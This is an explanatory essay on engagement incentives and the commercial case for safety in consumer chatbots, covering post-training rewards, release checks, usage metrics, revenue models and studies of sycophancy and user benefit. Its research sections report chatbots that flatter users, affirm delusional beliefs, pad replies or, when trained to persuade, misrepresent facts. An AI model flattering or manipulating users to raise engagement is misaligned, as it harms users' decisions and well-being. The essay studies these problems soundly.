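# Engagement incentives and commercially motivated safety in consumer chatbots

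## How consumer chatbots are trained, tested and paid for

A consumer chatbot is a program that answers members of the public in ordinary language, by text or voice. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, and Meta AI, which Meta has built into WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. A smaller group of products, companion apps, offers characters that act as a friend or partner. People use these programs for help with homework, letters, medical worries and loneliness, and a bad answer can harm them. Two commercial pressures affect how hard a company works to prevent this. Harming users can drive customers away and bring lawsuits. But many of these companies also earn more when people come back often and like what they read, and a chatbot can please its users in ways that don't benefit them. Both pressures act through how a company trains its model, what it tests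 before a release, which numbers it tracks and who pays.

### From base model to chatbot

Every such chatbot runs on a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers run an enormous body of text through the model and adjust its internal numbers so that the word that actually came next becomes slightly more probable each time. The result, called a base model, can continue almost any text but is poor at conversation. Given a question, it may produce more questions instead of an answer, because lists of questions are common in its training text.

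Two further stages, together called post-training, turn the base model into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes them for ChatGPT. The first is supervised fine-tuning, which resembles pre-training except that the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal responses, some written by people and some by existing models.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores rather than from ideal answers. Developers give the model a prompt, it writes responses, and a reward signal scores each one. An update then makes higher-scoring responses more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. Over many prompts, the model shifts towards whatever kinds of response score well.

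The scores come from several places. A program can check a mathematical answer against the known solution. For qualities that no program can check directly, developers often train a second model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and use its predictions as scores. OpenAI lists the considerations behind its own signals: whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (the company's public document on how its models should behave), and whether users like them. The company has not published its formula, but the simplest way to combine such signals is a weighted sum:

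R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

where each r is one score and each w is the weight the developers give it. An invented example shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose a curt but correct answer scores 1.0 for correctness and 0.4 for user liking, while a friendly answer with a mistake in it scores 0.5 and 0.9. With weights of 0.7 on correctness and 0.3 on liking, the correct answer wins by 0.82 to 0.62. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the friendly one wins by 0.74 to 0.64. Neither answer has changed, yet training now pushes the model the other way.

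Post-training also continues after a product is on sale. Between May 2024 and May 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT‑4o, then a main ChatGPT model. The updates focused on personality and helpfulness, and each involved new post-training. Staff often tested many small adjustments separately, then combined them into one release candidate. Other developers follow broadly the same stages but choose and weight their own signals.

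### How a company checks an update

OpenAI described four kinds of check on a candidate model, as they stood in May 2025.

Offline evaluations test the model on stored prompts, with no real users involved. They cover mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the company treats the results as a proxy for how useful people will find the model. These tests are quick to repeat and make it easy to compare each version with the last, but they measure only what their designers thought to include.

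Staff experts also spend a good deal of time talking to the new model, a practice OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". These testers know the Model Spec well and judge whether the model comes across as helpful and respectful in practice. Their opinions are harder to compare with other results than a score would be.

OpenAI's safety evaluations can block a release, though the blocking tests dealt mostly with direct harms that a malicious user might cause. The company also tested answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health. It tested for hallucination (confident false statements) and deception, but used those tests more to follow progress than to hold up a launch. For its most capable models, it also checked whether the model could give serious help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and had people inside and outside the company try to provoke harmful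 behaviour (red teaming).

The company then runs an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the candidate while others keep the existing version. It compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. This is the only one of the four checks that records how the public responds to the new model. Staff then weigh the results and decide whether to launch. That decision went wrong in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o and withdrew it within days.

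### What the usage figures measure

Companies follow their products through a handful of standard measures, most of which they inherited from websites and mobile apps.

| Measure | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Daily active users | The number of distinct people who use the product on a given day | How long they stay, what they do, and whether they opened it on purpose |
| Retention | The share of users who come back after a set period, such as a day or a month | Why they came back, and whether those who left already had what they needed |
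| Session length | The minutes, or sometimes the messages, between opening the product and leaving it | Whether the time went on useful work, idle talk or repeated attempts at one answer |
| Thumbs-up ratings | A user's verdict on one answer, usually soon after reading it | The views of everyone who did not click, and how the advice turned out |

Retention is the share of new users who return to a product after a given period. If 1,000 people sign up on the same day and 300 of them use the product again a month later, its one-month retention is 30 per cent. A company can raise its count of active users for a while by advertising for new ones even as retention falls, so the two numbers are more informative together.

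Companies also publish weekly or monthly user counts. Longer windows include more occasional users, and someone who asks one question in a week adds as much to a weekly total as someone who talks to the chatbot for three hours every night. Counting users is even harder when the chatbot is built into another product. Meta has reported a billion monthly users for Meta AI, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, cautions in *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) that outsiders can't tell how many of them chose to use it and how many triggered it once by accident.

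Measures of intensity can also give conflicting results. Between November 2024 and November 2025, traffic to ChatGPT's website grew about 1.5 times while its weekly users roughly tripled. Epoch AI suggests that people were moving to the mobile app, which web-traffic figures do not cover. In November 2025, ChatGPT users averaged 17 minutes a day in the app, up about 6 per cent since March, and Gemini users averaged about 11 minutes, up roughly 120 per cent. Time in the app does not measure how many messages people sent or how much text the model produced in reply, and both can change when a company alters a model's personality.

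### How a chatbot earns money

Subscriptions are the most familiar source of income. ChatGPT has a free version and three paid plans for individuals: Go, Plus and Pro. In 2025 Plus cost $20 a month and Pro $200, and in September 2026 OpenAI added a plan at $500 a month, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (2026). Under a flat fee, the company earns the same from a subscriber who sends ten messages in a month as from one who sends ten thousand, so its income from each subscriber depends on whether they renew. Usage affects subscription income indirectly, because people tend to cancel subscriptions they have stopped using and free users who reach a limit may decide to pay.

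Every answer takes computing time, so heavy users cost more to serve. If a message cost the company one cent, to take a hypothetical figure, a $20 subscriber who sent 300 messages a month would leave $17 after computing costs, while one who sent 3,000 would cost $30 and lose the company $10. More messages therefore do not always mean more profit, and companies do ration use. *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, from the market research firm Forrester, described AI use as still partly subsidized and noted that Anthropic had added usage limits that frustrated many customers. Users' habits also add to the cost, since six months after signing up they send about 50 per cent more messages a day, according to an OpenAI post relayed in TechWeb's *OpenAI：模型已覆盖全球超10亿活跃用户* (2026).

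Advertising ties revenue more closely to use, which changes the incentive. Advertisements in ChatGPT usually appear below an answer, and most advertisers pay per click or for a result such as a sale, according to the Chinese business outlet Caixin's *ChatGPT广告业务上线不足200天 年化经常性收入达10亿美元* (2026). Each additional answer creates another place for an advertisement. The link is still loose because payment depends on clicks and results, so a conversation about running shoes is worth more to an advertiser than a longer one about grief.

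A company can also take a share of what people buy. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said Meta will fund Muse, its free consumer agent, by taking a cut of transactions. An agent is a program that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. Under this model, Meta earns money only when users complete purchases, however long they spend talking to Muse.

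Business contracts come in two main forms. An employer may pay a fixed price for each staff member with access, much like a consumer subscription except that the user often isn't the one paying. Or a firm may build a model into its own software and pay for the amount of text the model processes. Under this metered pricing, the provider's revenue rises with every message, but the customer sees the bill and has a reason to keep it down.

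Companion apps commonly charge a subscription and sell extras, such as additional messages, voice calls, or clothes and gifts for a character. Much of what they sell is more time with a character or a closer relationship with it, so a user's attachment affects sales more directly than it does for a general assistant.

### Scale and revenue in late 2026

ChatGPT is by far the largest stand-alone chatbot. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* compares that time with the eight and a half years Facebook took to reach a billion. Facebook's 2012 figure counted monthly users, which is an easier threshold to reach. The research firm Emarketer forecast that 36.6 per cent of US internet users would use ChatGPT in 2026, 27.4 per cent Gemini and 5.4 per cent Claude, as reported in MediaPost's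 *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*.

Much of this use is personal. OpenAI and a Harvard economist classified 1.58 million messages that adults on consumer plans sent between May 2024 and July 2025. About half the messages were related to work at the start of that period, but by July 2025 about 73 per cent probably were not, according to the summary in *What ChatGPT Users Want*. The most common requests were for practical guidance and writing, at about 28 per cent each, followed by looking up information, at 21 per cent.

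Most ChatGPT users pay nothing. In December 2026 OpenAI announced more than 100 million paying subscribers, about one for every twelve weekly users, as Faisal reported in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026). That total includes business plans, and OpenAI has not published how many subscribers are on them.

OpenAI's revenue was $3.7 billion in 2024 and $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026). Annualized revenue is the revenue of a short period extended over twelve months, not the amount earned in a year. OpenAI calculates it by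 combining income from active subscriptions with a projection of metered use, according to Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026).

OpenAI's sources of revenue have shifted quickly. Epoch AI calculated that consumer subscriptions supplied at least 70 per cent of revenue in July 2025, multiplying 35 million subscribers by the $20 price of Plus. In November 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that most revenue now came from sales to businesses (凤凰网, *OpenAI总裁称公司大部分收入来自企业销售，预计2027年做好上市准备*, 2026). Advertising in ChatGPT had reached an annualized $3 billion, about 6 per cent of the total (박, *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*, 2026).

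Anthropic depends much less on consumers. Its revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45 per cent in three months, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz's commentary on the company's filing to sell shares. About 11,900 customers who each paid at least $100,000 over the year to September supplied 74 per cent of revenue, according to the investor site Sacra. The other 26 per cent came from about 40 million smaller customers. That group presumably includes small firms, which would make the consumer share lower still.

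Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue totals are not directly comparable. When a customer spends a dollar on a model through a partner's cloud service, Anthropic records the whole dollar as revenue, while OpenAI records only its share, about 20 cents, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. For Google and Meta, a chatbot is one part of a much larger business that earns most of its money from advertising. Some of the chatbot's earnings may show up elsewhere in that business, if it keeps people using a search engine or messaging app.

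## The commercial argument for safety and the objection from engagement

The commercial argument for safety is that a chatbot company will protect its users even where no law requires it, because harming them costs more than it earns. The argument has four premises:

1. Unsafe behaviour by a chatbot costs the company money, because customers leave or because courts and regulators impose damages and fines.
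2. The company can foresee those losses.
3. The losses are larger than what the behaviour earns.
4. The people who decide what to release compare the two and act on the result.

If all four hold, the company adopts safeguards voluntarily. A safeguard is any model behaviour, product limit or release rule that the company intends as protection for users.

### Where the argument comes from

The general form of the commercial argument belongs to the economics of product safety. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argued that firms would often make their products safer even if injured customers could not sue, because people avoid products they think are risky or pay less for them. They expected this pressure, together with regulation, to be strongest for widely sold products such as drugs and cars, whose faults attract attention. Studies of the few products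 that researchers had examined supported their argument, finding no measurable improvement in safety from lawsuits. Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) replied in the same journal with a defense of liability, *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*.

A chatbot as popular as ChatGPT is a widely sold product, and many of the people it might harm are its customers. Polinsky and Shavell conceded that market pressure does not protect people who aren't customers. But even for customers, the market pressure they describe works only if those customers believe the product is risky.

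Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, applied the argument to AI while all three worked at OpenAI. They reasoned that a company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years has good grounds to avoid scandals, lawsuits and burdensome rules. They thought these incentives were weaker in AI than in most industries because customers cannot inspect a complex model, developers may misjudge the risks themselves, and some harms fall on people who never bought the product. Competition weakens the incentives further if being first is valuable, because time spent on safety lets a rival get ahead. They also asked why drug companies, which gain from speed too, do not race to the bottom on safety in the same way. Their most plausible answer was that regulation, liability and market pressure already make drug companies pay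 for more of the harm they cause.

Haydn Belfield argued in *If your AI model is going to sell* (2023) that many of GPT‑4's most remarkable gains over earlier models were in safety, and that this work gave OpenAI a competitive advantage. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) adds that a reputation for safety probably helps a company recruit, and that safety research sometimes makes a product more useful. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, now a standard way to train chatbots, began as a safety technique.

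### When a safeguard pays

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put the comparison into mathematical form. Someone who might cause an accident spends an amount x on care, and faces a total expected cost of

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

Here p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and q is the probability that a lawsuit follows. The harm is h, and y is everything the person or firm owns, which caps what it can pay. A firm that cares only about its own costs chooses the x that minimises this total. The best x for society minimises x + p(x) · h, which counts all the harm. The two choices of x match only if a lawsuit is certain and the firm can pay in full. Otherwise the firm takes too little care, even when it knows the risks exactly.

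A company usually has to accept or reject a particular safeguard, so a simpler test will do. With reputation and delay added to Shavell's damages, a safeguard pays when

Q · C / (1 + r)ᵗ > F

Q is the probability that the chatbot causes a harm the safeguard would have prevented, and that a court, regulator or the public then holds the company responsible. C is the cost to the company if that happens, including lost customers. The company pays after t years and discounts future money at an annual rate r. F is the revenue it gives up by adopting the safeguard. Strictly, the company should subtract from F any computing costs it saves, which can be considerable if the safeguard mostly affects heavy users.

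Suppose, with invented numbers throughout, that a chatbot keeps some distressed users talking late into the night by agreeing with everything they say. Staff propose making it less agreeable in such conversations. They expect 25,000 subscribers to cancel as a result, each of whom would have paid another $200, so F is $5 million. Without the change, the company has a 10 per cent chance of bearing a $100 million cost. The table varies the circumstances, using a discount rate of 10 per cent a year.

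| Circumstances | Q | Delay | Expected loss today | Does the safeguard pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear harm, immediate cost | 10% | None | $10.0 million | Yes |
| Clear harm, slow courts | 10% | 5 years | $6.2 million | Yes |
| Slow courts, and causation is hard to prove | 5% | 5 years | $3.1 million | No |
| Slow courts, and the harm is spread over a million people | 2% | 5 years | $1.2 million | No |

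Delay alone does not reverse the decision in this example, but it leaves little margin. With a five-year wait, the safeguard pays only if Q is above about 8 per cent. Weak proof of causation can easily bring Q below that, because a distressed user often had other troubles and the company's lawyers will point to them. In the last row, a million users each lose $100 worth of sleep, money or working time. Few would notice the loss and hardly any would hire a lawyer over it. The total harm to users is the same in every row. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise warns that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace.

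A company can estimate F within weeks by running an A/B test of the safeguard, but it has to guess Q and C, which concern events that may be years away.

### How engagement changes the comparison

For many faults, engagement and safety do not conflict. A chatbot that leaks credit card numbers or invents court cases annoys its users, so fixing those faults wins customers. Flattery and emotional attachment are harder cases because users may enjoy them.

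The objection from engagement mainly targets the third premise, that unsafe behaviour loses more than it earns. If users enjoy the behaviour, both sides of the formula shift against the safeguard. Removing the behaviour drives some users away, which raises F. Their enjoyment also lowers Q, since people who like a product seldom complain about it or sue, and may never connect it with what has gone wrong in their lives.

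The objection from engagement also weakens the premise that companies can foresee their losses. High ratings and frequent visits look like success, and a company that relies on them may not look for harm. The people in charge also may not compare long-run gains and losses. A safeguard can immediately make it harder for a manager to meet this quarter's target for daily users, while the lawsuit it might prevent could arrive after that manager has changed jobs.

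Anthropic made part of this case in *Claude is a space to think*, which explains why Claude would not carry advertisements. It wrote that advertising would give it a reason to maximise how long people spend with Claude and how often they return, neither of which necessarily reflects how helpful Claude has been. It added that advertising incentives tend to expand once a company builds them into its revenue targets. Anthropic had less to lose than most from this position, because it earns most of its money from businesses. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) warns that commercial incentives and engagement measures may make sycophancy (excessive agreement or praise) a lasting trait of companion apps.

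Experiments offer some support for the objection. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that participants placed more trust in a sycophantic model, and warns that such preferences could reward companies for building more of them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Sales, vote shares and engagement rose, but so did misrepresentation and disinformation. Because the audiences were simulated, the result is better evidence of what such training can produce than of how real companies behave.

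Companies that want to be cautious still face competition. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged in February 2026 that the company was under intense commercial pressure and that its safety work made that pressure harder to manage, according to Fortune's *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (2026).

### The reply from trust

Defenders of the commercial argument can answer that this objection is short-sighted. People pay for advice they trust, and a chatbot that flatters them into bad decisions will eventually lose that trust. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) tells users, "Our goals are aligned with yours." The company reasoned that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, and that if ChatGPT really helps people, they will want it to do more and will subscribe long term.

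On this view, short tests overestimate F. If a flattering model raises next month's renewals but the average subscriber then leaves after ten months instead of fifteen, the company loses $100 per subscriber at $20 a month. F is then negative over the longer period, so the safeguard pays even if there is no chance of a lawsuit or scandal. This is the strongest form of the commercial argument because it does not depend on the company being caught. Flat-fee subscriptions strengthen it further, since long conversations raise the company's costs but not its revenue.

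The business market offers some support for the commercial argument. Kahn reported in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* that Anthropic's emphasis on safety was helping it win large corporate customers. But a firm choosing software for its staff has different concerns from a lonely person choosing a companion, and it is less likely to pay for flattery. Transformer's *How profits can drive AI safety*, an opinion piece from a fund that invests in AI safety companies, uses air travel to argue that safety creates trust and that progress depends on it. But air passengers hear about crashes, whereas someone who has had a year of bad advice from a friendly chatbot may not know the advice was bad.

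*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested consumer demand more directly. Its 1,500 participants made decisions such as dividing money or forecasting share prices, sometimes after talking to a standard chatbot and sometimes after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic. Participants found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again. The researchers also tested 54 other models from eight companies and found no significant rise in sycophancy since 2024.

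These results count against the simple view that the market rewards ever more flattery, but they are less reassuring about the current level of flattery. All 54 models gave more support than opposition to whatever the user was already inclined to do. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have found the amount users like best, which could still be more than is good for them. The tasks were also very different from personal conversations such as talking to a chatbot every night about a divorce.

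OpenAI and Anthropic agree that a short conversation can be a good one. OpenAI tracks whether people come back each day, week or month and treats this as evidence of usefulness, but Anthropic is more doubtful. Retention figures do not show why people return. The reply from trust is much stronger if most people return because earlier answers helped them than if they find it hard to stay away.

### What counts as an override

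The commercial argument and the objection predict different decisions when a safeguard threatens usage. A decision counts as a win for engagement, or an override, when measures of engagement or user approval lead a company to drop, weaken or delay a safeguard that evidence or staff supported. Engagement is how much people use the product, and approval is what they say they like.

"Because" in this definition means that engagement must have been the decisive reason, though not necessarily the only one. If the engagement figures had been neutral, the company would have kept the safeguard or introduced it on time. Showing this usually takes internal messages, test results or testimony. A gain in users after a company removes a safeguard is not enough, since the company may have removed it for other reasons.

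Three other situations can look like an override from outside the company. In an oversight, nobody measured the harm, so the people who approved the release had no warning to set aside. In a defensible trade-off, the company removes a safeguard because it did users more harm than good. And sometimes nobody proposed a safeguard. Engagement incentives may still be the cause if staff have stopped suggesting safeguards because they have learned that managers reject anything that lowers retention. The definition excludes such cases because there is no decision to examine, so a count of overrides will understate the influence of engagement.

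Suppose a team tests a reminder to take a break after two hours. Heavy users who see it report sleeping better, but average session length falls by 6 per cent, and the head of product cancels the reminder because of that fall. This counts as an override even if the head of product sincerely expected the lost usage to hurt the company, because the definition concerns the reason for the decision, not whether anyone acted in bad faith.

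Suppose a chatbot refuses every question about medicine doses. Nurses and carers complain, and a review finds that nearly all the refusals blocked harmless requests and prevented very little harm. The company limits the rule to questions that suggest an overdose, and usage rises. This trade-off is defensible because the review's findings would have justified it even if usage had stayed flat.

The classification can also change over time. For example, a company might release a more affectionate voice without testing its effect on lonely users, and six months later outside researchers might find that some of these users have stopped seeing friends. The release would be an oversight. If staff then proposed toning the voice down, and managers postponed the change until after the holidays to protect retention, the postponement would be an override.

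## Engagement, approval and benefit to the user

Benefit here means that a product leaves users better off by standards they would accept on reflection. Engagement and approval can both differ from benefit. A company that drops a safeguard because usage fell is treating usage as a sign of benefit, and product teams often treat ratings the same way.

For most requests, engagement, approval and benefit to the user go together. Someone who learns how to bleed a radiator is pleased with the answer, has a warmer house and will probably ask again when something else breaks.

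### Where they come apart

People usually rate an answer before they have seen its consequences. A woman might ask a chatbot for help writing to her estranged sister, give the draft a thumbs-up and send it, and then find that her sister stops replying. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found similar cases, in which users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". The researchers also looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher thumbs-up rate than the baseline.

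Other people return every day and wish they didn't. Sharma and colleagues describe users who consulted Claude before almost every small decision, including whether to shower or eat first, and who kept coming back after saying they meant to act independently. They would look like ideal customers in a retention report. Long conversations are just as ambiguous as a sign of benefit. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined chat logs from people experiencing delusions and found that after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation lasted more than twice as long on average.

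A useful correction can lower a user's approval and engagement. For example, a man might show a chatbot his plan for a café and learn that he has forgotten the rent. He might then click thumbs-down and ignore the app for a week while he finds cheaper premises. Both measures would fall, even though the correction saved him from bankruptcy. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried three chatbots, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

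### A user with two sets of preferences

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, showed mathematically how a company, such as a social media platform, can make people worse off by giving them more of what they use, even if it only wants to help them. They compared the company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loved the crisps or was hoping that someone would move them.

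In Kleinberg and his co-authors' model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item, the impulsive self wants another with probability p, which they call the content's "moreishness". If it does, the user continues automatically. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. It gains an average value v from each item while it remains interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, further items are worth nothing to it. With every item, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever else they could be doing.

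The reflective self decides whether to visit in the first place, and it correctly predicts what a visit will be worth, including the time it will lose to impulse. The company sees only how long people stay. The expected number of items in a visit, T, and their net value to the reflective self, S, are:

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the visit that the user wants, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. The second covers the overrun, when the user loses W on each extra item and gains nothing from it. If S would be negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero.

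For a chatbot, each item is one reply. Suppose W = 1, v = 3 and q = 0.5, and the company makes replies harder to leave, perhaps by ending each one with a tempting question.

| Moreishness (p) | Replies per visit (T) | Net value to the user (S) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 | 0 (the user quits) |

At p = 0.75, the user reads two and a half times as many replies as at p = 0 but gets a quarter of the value. A company that judged changes by session length would consider each one a success until the user abruptly left.

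A five-reply visit can also be excellent. For example, if p is 0 and q rises to 0.8 because the user is absorbed in learning Spanish, T is again 5 but S is 10. Session length alone is therefore not enough to tell the Spanish lesson from the overrun.

Padding can also mislead a company. A chatbot that spread a short answer over several messages might have p = 0, q = 0.75 and v = 1.5, in which case the user reads four replies for a net value of 2. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that whenever the version with the most engagement is worse for the user than the best available one, it must either be more moreish or hold the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item.

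Engagement remains a good guide to user benefit when no version of the product is very moreish and all versions give about the same value per item. In the model, if p never exceeds 0.05, v stays within 0.05 of 3, and the best version for the user averages two replies a visit, then maximising engagement reduces the user's value from roughly 4 by at most about 0.36. A chatbot that answers tax questions might come close to these conditions, but a character that appeals to users through its affection probably would not.

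The model fits chatbots imperfectly. A feed supplies the next item automatically, but a chatbot user normally has to type something, which gives the reflective self a chance to intervene. The model also leaves out habit, because in it, using the product today does not change what the user will want tomorrow.

### The defence of "healthy engagement"

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, reports that OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". The company's August 2025 statement on what it optimises ChatGPT for gives some idea of what that means. OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It defends tracking return visits by saying they show ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". In the same statement, it introduced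 break reminders for long sessions and promised better measures of long-term usefulness.

Kleinberg's model partly supports this defence. In the model, impulse can prolong a visit, but people start one only by reflective choice, so those who return expect to benefit. That makes the return rate a better measure of benefit than minutes of use. Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest that if visits grow longer while fewer people make them, the product has probably become harder to stop using.

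But a return visit shows only that the user expects some gain, however small. At p = 0.75, the user in the table keeps coming back even though they get only a quarter of the value that a better product would give. Opening an app late at night can also be as impulsive as reading one more reply. And people can be badly wrong about what they are gaining. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe users who returned to ChatGPT daily, for many hours, while it agreed with beliefs that were wrecking their lives.

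OpenAI measures success differently for different audiences. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026) tells finance chiefs that counting active users is no longer enough and that they should measure the work AI accomplishes. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* presents record daily and weekly user numbers as evidence of the company's own growth. This may be partly because an employer can count finished reports or resolved complaints, but nobody has a comparable count for someone who talks to ChatGPT about a divorce.

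### How to tell healthy return from unhealthy

One test is to ask people, when they are not using the chatbot, how much they want to use it, and compare their answers with how much they actually use it. At p = 0.75 in the example, the user wants two replies and reads five. Another test is to see how people respond to break reminders. Someone who still has a purpose will dismiss the reminder and carry on, so if many people leave as soon as it appears, they were probably staying on impulse.

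Psychologists also distinguish liking an activity from wanting to continue it, because people who are dependent on an activity can want to continue it even as they like it less. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, looked for this pattern in 2,028 British adults who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity so that some participants got a warm, relationship-seeking version and others a cool, formal one. Participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Over the same period, sadness at the end of conversations increased, and it increased faster with the warm versions.

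Across all versions, 45 per cent of participants came to like and want the chatbot more, a pattern that fits healthy use. Another 23 per cent came to want it more but like it less. These are trends over a month, not diagnoses of addiction, and they also appeared among participants who used the cool versions. The researchers estimated that the warm versions produced one additional case of the second pattern for every 23 people.

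Evidence on well-being would help most, but it is hard to interpret unless it comes from experiments. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) linked sustained companion use to slightly lower well-being later. That may be because people whose lives were already getting worse kept using their companions.

### Better measures and what they cost

A delayed survey asks people about a conversation after they have had time to see its effects. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in Britain talk to GPT‑4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with health, work or a relationship, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 76 per cent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, but their well-being was no better than the control group's. At least by this measure,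 a company would have been wrong to count followed advice as a benefit to users.

Delayed surveys can also find benefits that usage figures miss, since someone who felt better after one session and never came back would count as a lost user. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), one chatbot session reduced distress after a break-up, and some of the effect remained a month later, when distress scores had fallen by 9.8 points, against 7.3 in the control group. However, only 173 people answered at one month, and the researchers treated this analysis as exploratory.

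Response rates are a weakness of the method. Luettgau's team recruited participants through a research panel and kept about 95 per cent of them. A company emailing ordinary customers could expect far fewer replies, perhaps fewest from people who had left in disgust. The company would also need a comparison group, because familiarity with a chatbot affects opinions of it. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) studied people who received relationship advice from a chatbot over five days. They found that how useful people thought the chatbot was, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on whether it had any information about them.

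A company can show people the likely result of an answer before they rate it, instead of waiting weeks for the actual result. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried this with chatbots that advised shoppers. They trained one chatbot on immediate ratings and another on ratings that took a simulated outcome into account. A language model played the customers during training. Human participants then asked one of the chatbots about a product, decided whether to buy it, and rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met their needs.

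| Training | Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | Rating after the outcome | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings with simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The first ratings of the two chatbots were nearly the same. Shopping suits this method unusually well because it is easy to check whether a television has the promised resolution. A simulation can't predict with much confidence how someone's life will go after leaving a husband. Reflection also fails when people never discover their mistake. Sharma and colleagues found that most users who had acted on false beliefs endorsed by Claude still held those beliefs.

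A long-run holdout test keeps a random group of users on the old version of a product, or without a new feature, for months. Facebook has done this with notifications. The closest published equivalent for chatbots is probably the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues. They concluded that short-term ratings overstate how much people will like a relationship-seeking model later. These models also brought no measurable gain in emotional or social health.

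Holdouts are expensive because the company must keep an old model running, and they withhold a possible improvement from some users. Companies also update their models so often that a version could be obsolete before its results arrive. A longer test doesn't help if the company still looks only at retention, because a feature that slowly makes people dependent may do better on that measure after a year than after a week.

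### The charge of paternalism

One objection to all these measures is that adults can decide for themselves what is good for them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some OpenAI employees took this view in 2020, when staff argued over whether the companion app Replika should have access to the company's models. A company that overrules a woman who says she values her nightly conversations is claiming to understand her life better than she does. It could easily be wrong, especially if she is housebound and her friends are asleep.

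The usual reply is that users decide what counts as a benefit to them. Sharma and colleagues treat values as something each person has to discover, and warn that a model disempowers people when it substitutes its judgement for theirs, even if this is well meant. They do not count deferring to a chatbot as harmful in itself. OpenAI takes a similar position, which it calls "guiding—not deciding". If a user asks whether to leave a boyfriend, it says, ChatGPT should help them think the question through. Measuring benefit also does not restrict anyone, and a company can respond to a bad result by offering a quieter setting or a break reminder that users switch on themselves.

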